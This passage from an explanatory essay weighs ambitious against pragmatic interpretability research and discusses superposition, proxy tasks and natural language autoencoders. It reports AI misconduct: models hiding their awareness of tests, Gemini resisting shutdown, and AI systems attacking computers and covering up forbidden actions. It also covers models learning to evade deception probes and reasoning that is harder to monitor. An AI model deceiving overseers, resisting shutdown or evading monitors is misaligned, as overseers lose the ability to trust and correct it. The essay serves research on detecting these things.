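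The circuits suggest that full understanding may be achievable, at least in small models, but the two sides disagree about Gao's main claim, which is that understanding will help when problems are unfamiliar. He supports that claim with the debugger analogy and a plausible argument. He does not yet have a case in which a complete circuit solved a safety problem that simpler methods had failed to solve.

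One commenter under the essay questioned what Gao could mean by "full understanding", since no person can hold all the details of a large model in mind. Even answering a single question perfectly requires knowing that nothing elsewhere in the network would overturn the answer, so the person would still need those details. If a well-supported answer is enough, the commenter didn't see what made the project ambitious instead of pragmatic. But the commenter liked most of the research that Gao listed and thought the two of them might hardly disagree about what to do. Nanda and Lindsey had both commented on drafts of Gao's essay, so the two sides evidently still read each other's work despite the labels.

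### Cammarata's argument that networks are already legible

The ambitious programme would look far more realistic if ordinary networks were simpler than people thought. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they are. He had helped start circuits research at OpenAI, and his essay attracted wide attention in October 2026.

Cammarata argues against superposition, the theory that a network with too few units stores unrelated features in overlapping directions, so researchers have to untangle the features before they can study the network. He thinks that he and others misread the original evidence. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in the vision network InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into several dog units. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later use, but he now reports that no later unit uses that combination. Another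 famous unit responded to both cats and cars, apparently because both contain a V shape.

Cammarata's best evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Researchers had found almost no interpretable units in its last layer. He made some ordinary improvements to the architecture, without changing the network's size or training data, and now finds 99–100% of the units in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Superposition predicts that smaller networks will mix more unrelated things in each unit. Cammarata reports that their concepts became coarser instead, so that one unit covered many kinds of car where a larger network had a unit for each.

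For language models, he relies on preliminary audits. Counting a unit's positive and negative responses separately, he estimates that about 90% of units in Qwen3-32B, an open model, have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of units interpretable in an older model, by its most generous measure.

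These percentages depend heavily on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a unit that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this recursive generalisation and compares it to a branch growing smaller branches. The history makes sense in hindsight, but some chain of associations connects almost any two things. A fairer test would ask people to predict a unit's activity on new text from its description, or to tell real combinations from random ones. Cammarata warns against taking the score as precise, and says he kept a number mainly because early readers felt lost without one.

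*Media Monitor* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review article in which one researcher called the essay a major moment in scientific history. Potts said it was little more than a hunch and made the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% could both be roughly right if they measure different things. Two connected layers of 1,000 units each have 2,000 units to describe, but a million weights between them. Someone could correctly describe what each unit does and still not know how the units work together to refuse a request or write a proof. If Cammarata's argument holds up, it would remove one of the obstacles on Nanda and colleagues' list and perhaps end the crisis that Sharkey saw in research on features, but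 self-repair and long runs of actions would be as difficult as before.

### Whether task scores crowd out understanding

A 2026 objection to the pragmatic approach is that its proponents say they measure both understanding and usefulness, but will end up measuring only usefulness. Studying a model's internals takes a lot of time and money. If researchers have to compare this work on a task with prompting and other methods that take less of both, most of it will do worse and they will drop it. They will keep the methods that did best on the task, whether or not anyone learned how the model works.

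Suppose one team discovers how a model detects tests, but their method suppresses this detection no better than a prompt does. Another team finds a vector that suppresses it more effectively, without knowing why the vector works. Judged only on suppression, the second team's result is better, and the first team may not get another project. Nanda and colleagues could answer that the first team should have chosen a different task, such as predicting which changes to a prompt would trigger the detection. A score on that task would measure understanding, so the objection is to counting only tasks with an immediate use, not to proxy tasks in general.

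Nanda and colleagues hold studies of toy models and very small language models to a higher standard, because the results may not carry over to the most capable systems. Nanda led an analysis of modular addition that used a toy model and had no safety task. Under his team's current advice, a newcomer proposing the same study would first have to explain how it would be useful.

Some discoveries have also proved useful in ways nobody could have measured beforehand. Potts points out that the discovery of induction heads, the attention heads that continue a repeated pattern, later helped people design better versions of a different type of language model. He wants the field to do both deeper theory and more work with concrete results, and to depend less on AI safety as its purpose. Still, a few successes can't show how much untargeted research a field should fund, since nobody keeps track of the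 circuits that turned out to have no use.

### Training AI systems to do the interpreting

Another proposal is to leave full understanding to an AI. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) criticises pragmatic work for neglecting how a network's parts combine, and ambitious work for being indirect and perhaps impossible. It recommends training an AI assistant on a task that requires knowledge of another model's internals, such as predicting the effect of switching off certain units.

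Its example is the predictive concept decoder, which has two parts. An encoder reduces the model's activations to a short list of concepts, and a decoder receives only this list and predicts the model's behaviour from it. The two are trained together, first on a large amount of web text and then to answer people's questions. Because the decoder gets all its information about the activations from the list, a person can read the list to see what an answer was based on.

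This approach is attractive because more data and computing power should make the assistant better, which isn't true of a researcher studying circuits by hand. The argument is that, with enough of both, the assistant would have to understand the model completely to predict it. But good predictions don't require the right mechanism, as the two algorithms for modular addition illustrate, so the assistant's training would also have to include the effects of interventions. The complete understanding would also be inside another neural network, and people would have only the short list and the answers. Gao would probably count this as a very good pragmatic tool, since his debugger is supposed to show the programmer what is going on.

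### One method judged by both standards

A method from Anthropic that resembles this proposal is a good test of how far the two standards differ. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. The first, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into ordinary text. The second, the reconstructor, receives only that text and produces an activation ĥ. Training rewards the pair for making ĥ close to h, so the text has to carry much of the information in the activation.

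During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, some of these texts indicated that the model believed it was being tested, even though it had not written so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues supported the findings with other methods. They also used a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with natural language autoencoders did better than those with other tools, and could succeed even without access to the misaligned model's training data.

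By the pragmatic standard, this is an excellent result. The safety goal is to find out what a model is hiding, the benchmark is a sensible proxy for it, and the method beat its competitors. The main reservation is that training two copies of a large model is expensive and far from simple. Nanda and colleagues would want to know that the cheaper tools were tested fairly.

By Gao's standard the result is much weaker. His first measure would be quite easy to apply, because the reconstructor already produces ĥ, which one could put into the model in place of h to see how much worse the model gets. But even a high score would leave the text in doubt, because the verbaliser is a language model and can guess. If an activation carries the information that a user works night shifts in a hospital, the verbaliser may write "nurse", and nobody can trace that word to a part of the activation. Fraser-Taliente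 and colleagues state that the training doesn't explicitly reward explanations for being faithful or easy to interpret, so the verbaliser and reconstructor could in principle settle on phrases that help the reconstructor but mean something else to a person. The method scores nothing on Gao's second measure, because it describes what one activation contains, not how the network computed it or what later layers do with it.

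The weight-sparse circuits would get the opposite marks, scoring well on faithfulness but getting no credit for solving a safety problem. Which mark matters depends on the decision someone has to make. If a company has to decide next week whether to trust its test results, a text reading "this looks like a test" is valuable even if it is sometimes wrong, because staff can check it in other ways. A regulator who wants assurance that a model has no hidden goals needs much more than a tool that sometimes produces false claims and misses real problems.

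### When a proxy task stops tracking its goal

Nanda and colleagues recognise that proxy tasks are subject to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people start optimising for it. They give the example of a lie detector that only catches a model when it writes something like "I should lie now". If a model announces 95 of the 100 lies in a benchmark this way, the detector scores 95%. If a later model announces only 5 lies in 100, the detector catches 5% of them, but its score on the old benchmark is still 95%.

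Researchers can cause this by tuning a method to the quirks of one dataset, but it can also happen without any mistake on their part, because the models change. It has apparently already happened with tests of alignment. An easy way to measure whether a model is aware of a test is to count how often it says so. But the vectors that stopped Sonnet 4.5 from mentioning tests didn't change its behaviour, and Opus 4.6 had suspicions it didn't state. Both findings suggest that the count is a poor guide, and that a team using it as a proxy task could have mistakenly reported complete success.

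Developers can make matters worse by training on the measure. If they penalise a model whenever a probe detects deception, the model may learn either to be honest or to deceive in a way that the probe misses. One of Gao's readers argues that this limits every pragmatic method, since the more a developer uses a signal, the more the model learns to avoid it. Choosing between finished models by the signal also creates this pressure, though less than training against it does. This reader hopes that ambitious methods would be harder to evade and would let developers correct a problem at its source. Another reader imagines an AI that encrypts its thoughts, but neither essay gives any indication that a model has learned to do this.

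Nanda and colleagues advise researchers to keep looking for flaws in their own proxy tasks, to test on different kinds of data, and to change the task when it no longer tracks the goal. That last problem is hard to notice, because a researcher who could measure the goal directly wouldn't need a proxy. Gao's argument is most persuasive here, since anyone who knew that the lie detector responded to open admissions could have predicted when it would fail. But making that prediction requires understanding one detector, not the whole network, and a pragmatic researcher could easily do that by reading the examples the detector flags.

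### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

Anthropic had long been the best-known group pursuing the ambitious programme. On 3 December 2026 Lindsey wrote that the team had historically focused on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, by breaking them into interpretable components and explaining how these interact. Over the past year, he wrote, its priorities had shifted substantially towards work likely to affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. That horizon is much shorter than the ten years in DeepMind's post.

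Lindsey's reasons are mostly about how the models have changed. Developers have relied on reading what a model writes, including its reasoning, to catch bad behaviour. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, the simple method that explained Gemini's resistance to shutdown will work less often. Lindsey concludes that monitoring a model's activations directly has become more urgent. Both companies moved towards practical work, but DeepMind emphasises how much one can learn without looking inside a model, while Lindsey emphasises that this is getting harder.

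The other pressure comes from incidents in which Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computers and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Anthropic has had to explain publicly why this happened. Its investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted and what in the situation led it to act that way. A partial answer within weeks is more useful to them than a complete one in ten years. The team's applied work now consists mainly of monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes.

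Anthropic's team still does basic research on how models think and how they generalise from their training, and one of its stated aims is to anticipate how training will affect a model's alignment. The team is therefore still seeking knowledge that might apply to the next model, which Gao considers the most important part of the older programme. But Lindsey now describes research on model cognition "at different levels of abstraction", and such research can succeed without a complete list of a network's components.
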